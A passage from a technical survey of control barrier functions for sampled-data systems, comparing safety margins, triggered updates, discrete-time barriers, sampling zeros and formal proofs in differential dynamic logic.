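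If h(0) is nonnegative, both terms are nonnegative for s between 0 and T, so the state is safe during the whole hold. At s = T the inequality becomes h(T) ≥ (1 − c)h(0), so the next hold also starts from a safe state and the same argument applies to it.

This margin is at most half the linear one. The factor ½ appears because the error in h' starts at zero and grows during the hold, whereas the linear bound charges the final error from the start. The slope of α has also dropped out of the margin, and this is why the physical margin behaves so differently. In the new condition c/T plays the part of γ, so the strip has width

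½Tη ÷ (c/T) = T²η/(2c).

Halving the sampling period cuts it to a quarter. The same steep slope does not help the linear margin, because K contains the slope of α. With α(h) = γh, K equals K' + γK_h, where K_h is the Lipschitz constant of h, and the strip has width

KVT/γ = K'VT/γ + K_hVT.

Raising γ removes the first term but leaves the second, which is the most that h can change in one hold and shrinks only in proportion to T. The reachable-set margin also includes the change in α(h) during the hold, and it has a similar lower limit.

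The T² law holds for a fixed c, so the slope c/T has to grow with the control rate. A steeper slope lets the machine approach the boundary fast and brake late. If the designer instead fixes a gentler slope γ, then c = γT and the strip becomes ηT/(2γ), which is linear in T again.

On the disk from the previous section, with the point's speed capped at 1, the curvature term is h'' = −2|u|², so η = 2 and the margin is T. Substituting the tightened condition into the exact step gives

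h(next) ≥ (1 − c)h + T² − T²|u|².

Over one sampling period, the margin adds T² to h and the curvature of the edge subtracts T²|u|². Since |u| is at most 1, the margin removes the violation. With T = 0.1 s, a point on the edge has to move about 3 degrees inward from the tangent. It then follows a chord of the disk and reaches the edge again exactly at the next update, with h = 0.0025 halfway.

The margin can reduce the allowed acceleration only slightly, as it does for the car that may accelerate while its gap is widening. The car starts at h = 0, where the untightened condition allows 2.78 m/s². Here h'' is minus the acceleration, so if the car can accelerate at no more than 3 m/s², then η = 3. With updates every 20 ms, the tightened condition allows 2.76 m/s². With updates every half second, it allows 2.36 m/s², and the hold ends with h at +8 cm instead of the −35 cm reached without the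 margin.

### Four margins on two simulated vehicles

Breeden and colleagues compared the margins on two systems. One is a unicycle, a point that drives forward at up to 5 units per second and turns at up to 0.25 rad/s, steering around an obstacle of radius 10. The other is a spacecraft that must re-aim an instrument while keeping it pointed at least 36 degrees away from a fixed object such as the sun. The table gives the global version of each margin, which is the worst case over the whole safe set. The physical margins are the smallest that any choice of α can achieve.

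| Margin | Controller margin at T = 0.1 s: unicycle | Spacecraft | Physical margin, unicycle: T = 0.1 s | T = 0.01 s | Physical margin, spacecraft: T = 0.1 s | T = 0.01 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 14.2 | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 9.8 | 0.23 |
| Linear | 570 | 2.9 | 0.54 | 0.054 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Reachable-set | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.81 | 0.082 |
| Second-derivative | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.013 | 0.00013 |

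The figure of 10⁵⁰ comes from the exponent. The unicycle's barrier function has Lipschitz constants that add up to more than 1,100, so at T = 0.1 s the exponential is about e¹¹⁴. At a sampling period of 1 ms, the exponent is near 1 and the exponential margin's strip is 0.010 wide, only about twice the width of the linear one.

In the simulations, the exponential, linear and reachable-set margins used α(h) = h, for which the physical margin equals the controller margin. The global linear margin would therefore have kept the unicycle 570 units from an obstacle of radius 10. The unicycle turned away from its target under the exponential margin and both versions of the linear margin. The spacecraft drifted away from its target attitude under the global exponential, linear and reachable-set margins. Both vehicles completed their tasks under every version of the second-derivative margin.

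Breeden and colleagues then tried to send the unicycle through a corridor 0.3 units wide between two obstacles. It got through only with the second-derivative margin, in both the local and global forms. With the local reachable-set margin, the best of the others, it stopped at the entrance. The widths in the table explain this, since the corridor has room for strips 0.013 units wide along both sides but not for strips half a unit wide.

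The comparison also shows that the size of the controller margin is a poor guide to behaviour. For the spacecraft, the global second-derivative margin was larger than the local linear and local reachable-set margins, yet it let the spacecraft come closer to the forbidden direction because its strip was about ten times thinner. These results all come from simulations with an exact model. The ranking of the margins follows from the mathematics, and the simulations add evidence that the differences between them determine whether a vehicle can do its job.

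### Updating when the margin runs out

With a fixed sampling period, the controller updates its input far more often than necessary in the middle of the safe set, and possibly not often enough near the boundary. The same bounds can be used to set the time of the next update. An event-triggered controller monitors the state and recomputes the input when a safety condition is about to fail. A self-triggered controller calculates at each update how long the new input will remain safe, and does not measure the state again until then.

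Yang, Belta and Tron (2019), in *Self-triggered Control for Safety Critical Systems Using Control Barrier Functions*, built a self-triggered controller of this kind. After solving the QP for u_k, their program bounds how far the state can have moved after s seconds by

(‖f(x_k) + g(x_k)u_k‖/L)(e^(Ls) − 1),

where L is here the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. In this formula the exponential is necessary, because the bound starts from the current speed and not from the top speed. The program then computes the worst surplus within that distance, and the time at which this reaches zero is the safe period.

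The test system was a double integrator with position and speed limited to ±10. It started at position 6 with speed 5 and had to stop at −7. When the controller updated every 0.75 s, the system overshot and crossed the position limit at −10 between the third and fourth second. The self-triggered controller kept the system within the limits by updating more often as it neared −10. Once the system had settled, a separate rule that protects stability set the update interval at about 0.32 s.

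The safe period has to be based on the surplus, not on h. If the car travelling at 22 m/s, 60 m behind one travelling at 10 m/s, holds its permitted acceleration of 4.7 m/s², h reaches zero after 0.9 s. A rule that updated the input only then would never break the headway constraint during the hold, but the car would reach the boundary at 26 m/s and need to brake at 9 m/s², about the most that tyres can deliver on dry asphalt.

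A minimal filter meets the condition with equality whenever it intervenes, so both the surplus and the safe period are zero at that update. Yang and colleagues prove that updates do not accumulate near the target state, but their proof does not cover the safety boundary. A self-triggered filter therefore still needs a controller margin when it intervenes, to allow time before the next update.

An event-triggered design can avoid α altogether. *Taylor-Lagrange Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) uses Taylor's theorem with its exact remainder. For a constraint of relative degree two, such as the rule that the car stay five metres away, the theorem gives

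h(s) = h(0) + h'(0)s + ½h''(ξ)s²

for some instant ξ between 0 and s. The right-hand side equals h(s), so requiring it to be nonnegative excludes no safe motion. The instant ξ is unknown, however, so the controller takes the worst remainder over a box around the last sample and recomputes when the state leaves the box.

The method has one parameter, the length of time the expansion has to cover. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Triggered Adaptive Taylor-Lagrange Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that a fixed value can either make the constraint conflict with the actuator limits or cause needless updates. At each update, their controller tries a list of candidate intervals and uses the longest one for which the QP has a solution. It recomputes when the state leaves the box or the interval expires. In a cruise-control simulation, it found feasible inputs more reliably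 than the version with a fixed interval, and with fewer updates.

Event triggering assumes that something monitors the state continuously. On a digital machine the monitor is itself a sampled program, so the box needs a margin for how far the state can move between two checks. Self-triggering avoids this problem by computing the time of the next update from the current sample alone, and *HJB-based online safety-embedded critic learning for uncertain systems with self-triggered mechanism* (2025) gives this as its reason for using the method. The paper's controller learns an approximately optimal control law online under a robust barrier constraint.

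Triggers can also determine which constraints the QP contains. In *Safe Consensus of Cooperative Manipulation with Hierarchical Event-Triggered Control Barrier Functions* (2026), several robot arms carry out a task together, and the constraint that keeps two hands apart is added to the QP only once the hands come within an alert distance. That distance is larger than the smallest permitted separation, so the constraint is active before h can turn negative. The constraint is removed once the hands are farther apart than a second, larger threshold, which prevents rapid toggling.

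### Disturbances, sensor errors, rounding and other agents

The linear margin extends easily to other sources of error, because it needs only a bound on the distance between the true state and the state that the filter used. In *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2023) allow a measurement error of up to ε and a disturbance that pushes the state at a speed of up to W. The distance is then at most ε + T(V + W), so the margin becomes K(ε + T(V + W)). They also give a reachable-set version, which they used in their simulation.

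In that simulation a wheeled robot had to stay 5 m from the centre of an obstacle, with position errors of up to half a metre and updates every 0.1 s. The robot collided under the ordinary filter but stayed safe under the robust one in 100 random runs. The smallest h in each run averaged 33.8 with the robust filter, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary filter without errors. Oruganti and colleagues describe the difference as 32.6 m of lost space, but their h is a squared distance. At its closest, the robot was about 2.7 m outside its limit with the robust filter, compared with 12 cm for the ordinary filter without errors.

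Sampling accounts for little of this caution. In Oruganti and colleagues' results, the margin grows only from 32.0 at a sampling time of 10 ms to 34.8 at 100 ms, so running that filter ten times faster would have reduced the margin by less than a tenth. The rest of the margin comes from the sensor error and the disturbance. *Control Barrier Function Meets Interval Analysis* (2021) handles errors in measurement and in the delivered input together. Its method computes with intervals instead of single numbers, so one calculation encloses every possible value of the barrier condition.

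Rounding is a further source of error when a machine sends its state over a network. Niu, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling and Quantization-Aware Control Barrier Functions...*, consider a cloud controller that receives a sampled and quantised state, meaning one rounded to a limited list of values, and computes with finite precision. They bound the errors from sampling, quantisation and finite precision separately, and tighten the barrier condition to allow for them. They also choose the list of values to suit the barrier. This is a facility location problem, like placing a few warehouses so that every customer has one nearby, and a greedy algorithm solves it approximately. They test the method on a model of a chemical reactor.

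Usevitch (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, proves a margin of the same linear form for several agents at once. The safe set consists of the states at which a symmetric matrix H(x) has no negative eigenvalue, which lets a designer express constraints such as "at least two of these three conditions hold". The theory also covers agents that deliberately try to break the constraint. The margin's constants refer to the combined state of all the agents, whose top speed grows like √N for N similar agents. The margin therefore widens as agents are added, even if each one's top speed stays the same.

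People's motion is harder to bound, because no existing worst-case model of a pedestrian leaves a robot room to move. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) therefore use a linear margin for the hold and a second margin for errors in predicting what the people nearby will do. They tune the second margin from data with conformal risk control, a statistical method that keeps an expected loss below a chosen level. This reduced collisions in simulated crowds compared with an ordinary filter. The guarantee gives a probability that the robot stays safe during one hold, so the guaranteed probability is lower for a long walk, which contains many holds.

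### Infeasible programs and timid robots

Critics of margins object that a filter with a guarantee is useless if its QP has no solution or the robot doesn't move. There is good evidence for this, some of it from people who design margins. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) extends the second-derivative margin to constraints of higher relative degree. It applies the margin to the last function in a chain like ν = h' + p₁h from the exponential CBF, the one whose derivative contains the input. In the paper's first test, a simulated unicycle with updates every 0.1 s had to avoid a round obstacle and reach a region directly behind it within five seconds, starting from each of four headings.

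| Initial heading | Barrier without margin | Barrier with margin | Margin and slack variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (towards the obstacle) | Crosses the obstacle's edge | Infeasible | Safe, reaches the target |
| 15° | Crosses the obstacle's edge | Infeasible | Safe, reaches the target |
| 30° | Safe | Infeasible | Safe, reaches the target |
| 90° | Safe | Infeasible | Safe, reaches the target |

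With the margin, the program failed in all four cases, including the two in which the ordinary barrier had been safe. In those two, the failure came from the deadline rather than the obstacle. Liu and colleagues had also written the deadline as a barrier, with a target region that shrinks over time, and the margin made that constraint too tight.

Their remedy is a slack variable that preserves the guarantee. The relaxation that many implementers use lets the controller violate the safety constraint for a penalty, whereas this slack changes only how much of the barrier's current value must remain after the hold. In the notation used above, it lets c rise towards 1 when the program would otherwise have no solution. The proof holds for every c up to 1, so the state stays safe. The slack widens the choice of inputs, but even with c = 1 the actuators may be too weak for any input to satisfy the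 constraint.

Breeden and colleagues give a condition under which an input always exists. Suppose there are positive constants Γ and m such that at every safe state some admissible input achieves

h' ≥ −Γh + m.

Let M be the largest value of −h'' over the safe set and all admissible inputs. Then the tightened QP has a solution at every safe state provided that

T ≤ min{c/Γ, 2m/M}.

The machine can achieve h' = −Γh + m, and the condition never requires more than −(c/T)h + ½TM. The machine can therefore meet the condition if c/T ≥ Γ and m ≥ ½TM, which give the two limits on T. On the unit disk with speed capped at 1, the values Γ = 1, m = 1, M = 2 and c = 1 satisfy the hypothesis and give T ≤ 1 s. The point can then cover a whole radius in a single hold, so the objection fails for a system this simple.

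It has more force when m is small. A control barrier function only needs an input that keeps h from falling at the boundary, but the theorem needs one that raises h at a rate of at least m. This spare control authority compensates for holding the input constant between samples, and some safe sets don't have it. At the tip of the ellipse that Brunke and colleagues used for their quadrotor, both h and h' are zero for every input, so no positive m exists and the theorem allows no sampling period. The tightened QP has no solution there, however fast the filter runs. This is arguably an improvement, since the untightened filter passed any input through at that state without warning, and an infeasible QP at least shows the engineer that the set is at fault.

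The remaining difficulty is computing the bound M, or its local version η. This requires second derivatives of h along the motion, and hence first derivatives of f and g, over every state the machine might reach in one hold. Liu and colleagues evaluate a formula for the bound at three to five points along a predicted path and add a Lipschitz correction for the gaps. The proof is valid only if that correction is large enough, which depends on another constant that someone has to supply. The calculation is short for a unicycle, but if a humanoid's foot strikes the floor during the hold, f is not continuous and none of these margins applies through the impact.

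## The view that safety should be designed on a discrete-time model

The margins described so far keep the derivative condition and account for the hold with a worst-case bound. A designer who knows that the input will stay constant for T seconds can instead compute the machine's state at the end of the hold and put the condition on that state. The model is then a map F from the current state and input to the next state, x(next) = F(x, u), and the filter no longer needs the derivatives of h.

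### A condition on one control step

A function h is a discrete-time CBF if at every state some admissible input achieves

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

Here γ is the largest fraction of h that one step may use up, rather than a rate per second. After k steps, h is at least (1 − γ)^k times its starting value, so a machine that starts in the safe set is in it at every update. This proof does not require a continuous control law, so the chattering that undermined the continuous-time theorem does not affect it. Agrawal and Sreenath introduced the condition in 2017 and applied it to two-legged walking robots.

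The hard part of the definition is showing that some admissible input satisfies the inequality. Many predictive controllers impose the inequality on several future steps at once, but Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Predictive Control for Safety-Critical Systems using Taylor's Theorem with Lagrange Remainder* that the designers of these controllers do not always establish that h is a valid barrier. When they do not, the guarantee does not carry over to the controller.

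Supporters of this view can argue that the ordinary filter already uses a discrete-time model, and a poor one. Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, show that if F is a single Euler step, x + T(f + gu), and the tangent of h at the current state replaces h, the inequality becomes

L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −(γ/T)h,

which is the continuous-time condition. Its violations then come from the two approximations. On the disk with x' = u, the Euler step is exact but the tangent is not, and the missing piece is the term T²|u|² that carried the point over the edge.

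Keeping that term also makes the filter less cautious than a margin when the point moves slower than its top speed. For a point on the edge with T = 0.1 s and a top speed of 1, the second-derivative margin and the discrete-time condition both require a turn of about 3 degrees inward at top speed. At half that speed, the margin is still sized for the top speed and requires 5.7 degrees, while the discrete-time condition requires 1.4.

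### What happens between the two ends

The inequality constrains only the two ends of a step. Suppose a robot moves at 2 m/s, updates every 0.1 s, and must avoid a pole of radius 5 cm. It starts a hold 10 cm in front of the pole's centre, heads straight for it, and ends the hold 10 cm behind it. With h = |x|² − 0.05², both ends have the same positive h, so the condition holds for every γ even though the robot has driven through the pole.

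The error between samples is much smaller when obstacles are large and holds are short. A robot moving at speed V that starts and ends a hold of length T on the edge of a round obstacle of radius R cuts across it to a depth of about (VT)²/(8R). For a radius of 1 m and a speed of 2 m/s, that is 5 mm at 10 Hz and 0.2 mm at 50 Hz. A better one-step model does not remove the error. Liu, Wu and colleagues write h at the next sample exactly, with an integral remainder, and note that a nonnegative value there still does not guarantee safety between samples.

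### The loss of the quadratic program

The continuous-time condition is linear in the input, which appears only as a factor of L_g h. In discrete time, the input sits inside h(F(x, u)), and h is rarely linear. For the robot in front of the pole, the filter allows a velocity that passes the pole on the left and one that passes on the right, but their average drives the robot into it. The permitted inputs therefore do not form a convex set, and a solver that improves its answer step by step may return an input that is not the closest safe one, or find none.

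*Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) describes the favourable case, in which the input enters F linearly and h is concave, so the problem is convex and solvers handle it reliably. Many discrete-time formulations assume a concave h, as on the disk. This is a strong assumption because it makes the safe set convex, and the space around an obstacle is not convex. In *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions*, Usevitch, Paredes Salazar and Goel (2025) regard the nonconvex optimisation as a crucial limitation because it hinders computing safe inputs in real time. They avoid it with matrix barrier functions, which require a symmetric matrix to have no negative eigenvalue and let convex optimisation handle nonconvex safe sets. They tested the method on a simulated bicopter.

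Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, remove the need for F instead. They train a network Q(x, u) to estimate the smallest safety margin that the car will ever have if it takes action u now and drives as safely as possible afterwards. With V(x) the best value of Q over all actions, the condition becomes

Q(x, u) ≥ (1 − γ)V(x).

They trained Q for more than three weeks in a car-racing simulator and ran the filter at 30 Hz. In a study with 83 people, the filter improved safety and satisfaction compared with unassisted driving. Drivers also felt more in control than with a filter that takes over at the last moment. The guarantee applies to the exact V and not to the trained estimate, whose validity they leave to separate verification. It also covers only the end of each time step, and a car at 200 km/h travels almost 2 m during a step.

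### Barriers on approximate one-step models

Most machines have no formula for F, because it requires the exact solution of the equations of motion. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, therefore work with Runge-Kutta models, which estimate the next state from one or more evaluations of f + gu within the step. Their filter solves

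minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² subject to h(F(x, u)) ≥ h(x) − Tα(h(x)),

where F is now the approximate model. They prove practical safety for the true system. Unlike the theorem of Bahati and colleagues, which covers all times, theirs covers only the update instants.

The theorem has three assumptions.

- Some input satisfies the constraint at every state, outside the safe set as well as inside. The term Tα(h) must also never exceed h within the set.
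- The function h is Lipschitz near the safe set, and it falls below some fixed negative level at any given distance outside. A twice-differentiable h has the second property if its safe set is closed and bounded and its gradient does not vanish on the boundary.
- The model's error over one step shrinks faster than T. Runge-Kutta models achieve this if f and g are locally Lipschitz and the controller's output stays under a bound that does not depend on T.

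Outside the safe set, the constraint raises h by an amount proportional to the period T in each step, while model error can lower h by an amount that shrinks faster than T. If T is short enough, h therefore increases at any state that is more than a little way outside the set. The controller has to be bounded but need not be continuous, which is an advantage over the argument from fast rates.

Taylor and colleagues deliberately gave up the guarantee of safety between updates. They argue that it requires margins that depend on constants that are hard to estimate. Making the controller less conservative, they say, then takes very high update rates, which may excite motions that the model leaves out. They add that violations between fast updates may be too small to detect.

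They also show how to keep the problem convex. For a pendulum with a motor at its pivot, a concave h that depends only on the angle needs a model with two evaluations, and one that also depends on speed needs one evaluation. With too few evaluations, the input does not affect h within the step, and with too many, it can enter through the nonlinear terms and make the problem nonconvex.

In simulations of a single and a double pendulum, each with eleven sampling periods and hundreds of starting states, the worst distance from the safe set fell once the sampling period T was short enough. The simulations with angle limits cast doubt on the assumption that the controller is bounded, because the torque required can grow as T shrinks. A single pendulum at its limit of 1 radian, swinging outward at 5 radians per second, has to be back within the limit one step later. This takes a torque of about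 10/T in units where gravity's largest torque on the pendulum is 1, which is 20 at T = 0.5 s and 200 at T = 0.05 s. The simulation applies this torque because the filter has no torque limit.

### A constant that covers the hold

Tan and colleagues extend the guarantee to all times by adding a constant to the discrete-time condition:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now) + δ, with δ ≥ K_h V T.

As before, K_h is the Lipschitz constant of h and V is the top speed of the state. If some input always satisfies this condition, they call h a zero-order CBF, because the input is under a zero-order hold and the condition contains no derivatives. If h is nonnegative when the hold starts, it is at least δ when the hold ends. It can change by at most K_h V T during the hold, so it cannot have been negative in between.

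The constant margin puts a strip of width at least K_h V T out of reach, the same lower limit as for the linear margin. If h is the distance to a wall, a vehicle with a top speed of 5 m/s and updates every 0.1 s has to end every hold at least half a metre away. The strip for the second-derivative margin shrinks with T² and is far thinner at ordinary update rates. Half the constant would suffice if h depends only on the state and the first state already has h ≥ δ, because h is then at least δ at both ends of every hold and cannot fall below zero and return to δ within one hold. The strip would still shrink only in proportion to T.

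The paper's own test uses a much smaller δ than the theorem requires. A mass whose acceleration is the input starts at speed 2 and has to stop before position 10, with T = 0.1 s and δ = 0.01. The starting speed alone requires δ to be at least 0.2. The mass stayed safe, but the theorem does not guarantee this for such a small δ.

The zero-order condition also accepts constraints that depend on the input itself. In Tan and colleagues' second simulation, a wheeled robot drives over uneven ground, and whether it tips over depends on the product of its commanded speed and turning rate. The robot rolled over under the unfiltered controller but not under the filtered one. The paper offers three ways to evaluate the condition. A linearised model gives a constraint that is linear in the input if h is linearised too. Numerical integration handles general dynamics but needs a nonlinear solver. Where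 only a physics simulator is available, the program can try many inputs in parallel and keep the safe one closest to the proposed input. Each method has a prediction error, which the designer adds to δ.

### Letting the period vary

The number γ has a meaning only together with T. A γ of 0.1 lets h decay at 10.5 per second when the filter updates every 10 ms, but only at 5.3 per second when it updates every 20 ms. Domenighini, Pazzaglia and colleagues, in *Resource-Aware Rate-Adaptive Control...*, write the condition with a rate r instead,

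h(next) ≥ h(now)·e^(−rT),

and let the optimiser choose T along with the input. Long periods save computing time, so the cost function penalises short ones.

In a simulation, three robots shared one processor while steering around obstacles. Each update took 50 ms of computation, so a scheduling check gave every robot the shortest update period that left the others enough processor time, up to 400 ms. The robots updated more often near obstacles than in the open.

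| Period | Processor load | Time until the last robot had passed its obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | 60% | 6.1 s |
| Fixed at 0.25 s | 60% | 6.6 s |
| Fixed at 0.15 s | 100% | 7.4 s |

With a fixed period of 0.4 s, the optimisation had no solution near the obstacles. Domenighini and colleagues rely on short periods for safety between updates, but their method lengthens them. A robot that covers 3.75 m in 6.1 s travels about 25 cm during the longest hold. Adding a constant like δ that grows with the chosen T would guarantee safety between updates, but would discourage the long periods that make the method worthwhile.

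### How sampling changes the relative degree and adds zeros

In discrete time, the relative degree is the number of updates it takes for an input to show up in h, as *Model Predictive Regulation* (2013) defines it. The answer depends on the model. For a mass with position p, speed v and acceleration u, the exact step is

p(next) = p + Tv + ½T²u,

so a limit on position has relative degree two in continuous time and one after sampling. The Euler model drops the last term, and the input then needs two steps to reach p. Tan and colleagues show that a Runge-Kutta model brings the input into the condition only if its order is at least the continuous-time relative degree. With a good enough model, the designer no longer needs an exponential CBF.

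The input has little effect on the next position, however, because its coefficient, ½T², is 0.0002 at 50 Hz. Suppose the mass has reached its limit, is moving outward at speed v, and has to be exactly at the limit again at the next update. Setting p(next) = p gives u = −2v/T, and the velocity when the hold ends is v + Tu = −v. The next update requires the opposite input, and the input keeps alternating indefinitely. With v = 1 m/s and T = 0.1 s, the acceleration alternates between −20 and +20 m/s². The mass is exactly at the limit at every sample, but it swings 2.5 cm past the limit during every other hold. At T = 20 ms, the swing shrinks to 5 mm and the acceleration grows to 100 m/s².

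Control theorists describe this behaviour with zeros. A sampled linear system has a zero at λ if, from a suitable starting state, an input that is multiplied by λ at every update can keep the output at zero at every sample. For the mass, λ is −1. If |λ| exceeds 1, the input and the rest of the state grow without limit while the sampled output stays at zero. *Zeros of Sampled Systems* (Åström, Hagander and Sternby, 1984) proves where the zeros go as the sampling period becomes very short or very long. Many of these zeros have no counterpart in the continuous-time system, because the hold and the sampling together create them.

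Sampling adds r − 1 zeros to a system of relative degree r. As the sampling period shrinks, these zeros approach the roots of fixed polynomials. Wittenmark (1986) lists the polynomials in *A Property of the Extra Zeros Due to Sampling* and proves that all their roots are negative real numbers. For a pure chain of integrators, the added zeros equal these roots at any sampling period.

| Integrators between input and h | Polynomial | Largest zero in size |
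|---|---|---|
| 2 | z + 1 | −1 |
| 3 | z² + 4z + 1 | −3.73 |
| 4 | z³ + 11z² + 11z + 1 | −9.90 |
| 5 | z⁴ + 26z³ + 66z² + 26z + 1 | −23.2 |

If the input is the rate of change of acceleration, three integrators separate it from position. Holding the position constant at the sampling instants then requires an input that changes sign and grows 3.73-fold at each update, reaching about half a million times its first value after ten updates. For this reason, Wittenmark warns designers of digital controllers against cancelling zeros outside the unit circle.

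A faster control rate makes the problem worse. *A Renewed Look at Zeros of Sampled-Data Systems* (Yamamoto, Yamamoto and Niculescu, 2017) tracks the zeros of a stable third-order system with no zeros of its own. One of the zeros added by sampling is harmless at periods above about 0.96 s, but it is −1.87 at 0.5 s and approaches −3.73 as the period shrinks. The paper also proves that the output is nonzero at almost every instant between the samples, so one more measurement inside the hold exposes the hidden motion. The counterpart for a safety filter would be to impose the condition at an intermediate instant as well as at the end.

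*Station-keeping of L₂ halo orbits under sampled-data model predictive control* (2022) finds that sampling adds three unstable hidden dimensions to a spacecraft model, which rules out the usual way of inverting the dynamics. Sampling at more than one rate is an established remedy for this problem. In simulation, a multirate controller gave better results than holding the continuous-time controller's output between samples, though multirate designs are known to lack robustness.

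### Hidden states that the filter does not protect

Continuous-time filters can also leave part of the state to run away. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, examine the states that remain free when h has a lower relative degree than the system has states. In one of their examples, the equations are

x₁' = x₂, x₂' = u, x₃' = 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃,

and the safe set is x₁ ≥ 0. Without a filter, the reference controller steers the system to rest and never makes x₁ negative. The filter intervenes anyway, because x₁ approaches zero faster than the barrier condition allows. Its exponential CBF keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ nonnegative, so 3x₁ + x₂ is nonnegative too and x₃' ≥ x₃. Once x₃ is positive, it grows exponentially. The filter has kept its promise about x₁ and destabilised a system that was both safe and stable without it.

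Choi and colleagues rule this out with what they call a minimum-phase condition, after the classical term for systems whose hidden dynamics are stable when the output stays at zero. Their condition holds if the slack in the barrier condition, which can never be negative, could stabilise the hidden states. For linear systems with one input, it can do so only if those states are stable by themselves. The requirement is less strict for nonlinear systems. For a pole on a cart with drag, an ordinary filter kept the pole within 60 degrees of upright while the cart drifted away. A control law designed to stabilise the cart also failed when the rates in the exponential CBF were 2 per second, but succeeded when they were 10. The theorem guarantees that a bounded motion is possible under the filter, but a particular proposed input may still lead to an unbounded one. A second input can help because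 the filter can use it to satisfy a stability constraint as well as the barrier condition.

Choi and colleagues prove these results in continuous time, but sampling can change which states are hidden. For three integrators with a position limit, the relative degree equals the number of states, so a continuous-time analysis finds no hidden states. On an exact one-step model the relative degree is one, so speed and acceleration are hidden, and their dynamics contain the zero at −3.73. The theorems on sampling zeros establish this for linear systems that hold the output exactly at zero. They do not cover a filter, which imposes an inequality and forces equality only while the proposed input would violate it.

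The inequality may help more here than in continuous time. In the example with x₃, the hidden state grows in one direction and the slack can only push it further that way. But the motion from a negative zero changes sign at every update, so slack at the right update can cancel it. For example, the mass at its limit can drift inward for one hold and come to rest there. A filter that makes the smallest possible correction will not do this by itself, so whether the oscillation dies out depends on what the learned controller proposes.

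## The view that the clock and the network belong inside the proof

The approaches described so far start from a model that omits either the hold or the motion between updates, and then bound the effect of the omission. Researchers in formal verification, the field that proves programs correct, instead write the control program, its timer and the machine's differential equations into one model and prove that model safe. If the controller is a neural network, they include the network too. The theorem then covers a system that measures, computes an input, holds it for a while and starts again, so it needs no later correction for sampling.

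### Programs that contain differential equations

Differential dynamic logic is a language for such models, together with rules for proving things about them. Its programs have assignments, tests, choices and loops, like ordinary programs, plus a differential equation that runs for a while. The statement

x' = v, v' = a & x ≤ 10

moves a car for as long as x ≤ 10 holds, and it may stop at any earlier moment. The central formula, [α]φ, means that φ holds after every possible run of the program α. Because the equation may stop at any moment, "every run" takes in every instant of the motion. The robot that drove through a pole between two safe samples would make the formula false.

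KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, checks each proof step against a small core of trusted rules. Many of these rules use quantities that stay constant or bounded along the motion, so a proof can succeed even when the differential equation has no closed-form solution.

The models usually describe a control envelope, which gives the condition under which each action is safe and leaves the controller free to choose among the safe actions. *CESAR* (2023) describes a method for deriving these conditions automatically and uses a train as its example. The train may always brake, but it may accelerate only if enough track remains. A safety proof for the envelope covers every controller that stays inside it.

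### The distance a clock costs

Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, compare two models of a car that has to stop before a position m. The car either accelerates at A or brakes at B. From speed v it needs a distance v²/(2B) to stop, so it must start braking by θ = m − v²/(2B). In the notation used so far, h = θ − x.

The first model is event-triggered:

((brake ∪ ?x < θ; accelerate); (plant & x ≤ θ ∪ plant & x ≥ θ))*

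The sign ∪ denotes a choice, the question mark marks a test, "plant" stands for the equations of motion, and the star means that everything repeats any number of times. The controller may always brake, but it may accelerate only while x < θ. Each stretch of motion stays on one side of θ, so when the car reaches θ, the controller must run again before the car can cross, and its only option then is to brake. Braking keeps h constant, and the car stops exactly at m.

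This model is easy to prove safe, but it needs a controller that notices the boundary at the very instant the car reaches it. The time-triggered model replaces that with a clock:

((brake ∪ ?x < θ_T; accelerate); t := 0; plant, t' = 1 & t ≤ T)*

The motion now lasts for any time up to T before the controller runs again, so the controller has to stop accelerating earlier. While the car accelerates, h changes at the rate −v(1 + A/B), because the car uses up distance and its stopping distance grows too. Over a full hold, h therefore falls by

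(1 + A/B)(vT + ½AT²),

and θ_T lies that much before θ.

For a car at 22 m/s that can accelerate at 3 m/s² and brake at 6 m/s², the event-triggered controller starts to brake 40.3 m before the line. The time-triggered controller needs a reserve on top of that, which is 0.66 m if it runs at least every 20 ms, 3.3 m at 100 ms and 17 m at 500 ms. The reserve is exact, because a car that just passes the test, accelerates for the whole hold and then brakes stops at the line. Unlike the margins discussed earlier, it contains no Lipschitz constant and no worst case over other inputs. It applies only to accelerating. A car needs a reserve of only vT to hold its speed, or 2.2 m at 100 ms. At the same period, a car at rest may start moving if it is more than about 2 cm from the line, and this distance shrinks with T², as the second-derivative margin's strip does.

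The clock also makes the proof cover irregular updates, since the motion may end at any time up to T. *Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) lets an opponent choose the length of each interval, between T/2 and T. The lower limit is needed because the car also has to reach its goal, and an opponent who could choose zero-length intervals would keep it from ever arriving.

### Turning the first proof into the second

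The event-triggered proof is the easier one, and Prebet and Platzer show how to reuse it. A program α refines a program β if β can reach every state that α can reach from the same start. Anything that holds after all runs of β then holds after all runs of α. Four changes lead from the event-triggered model to the time-triggered one:

1. Delete the branch in which the car moves beyond θ. The remaining program can do less than before.
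2. Add the clock t. Nothing else reads it yet, so the car moves as before.
3. Replace the test x < θ with x < θ_T. This needs θ_T ≤ θ, which holds because A, B and T are positive.
4. Replace the limit x ≤ θ on the motion with t ≤ T. This needs a proof that, after the stricter controller has chosen, the car cannot pass θ within T seconds.

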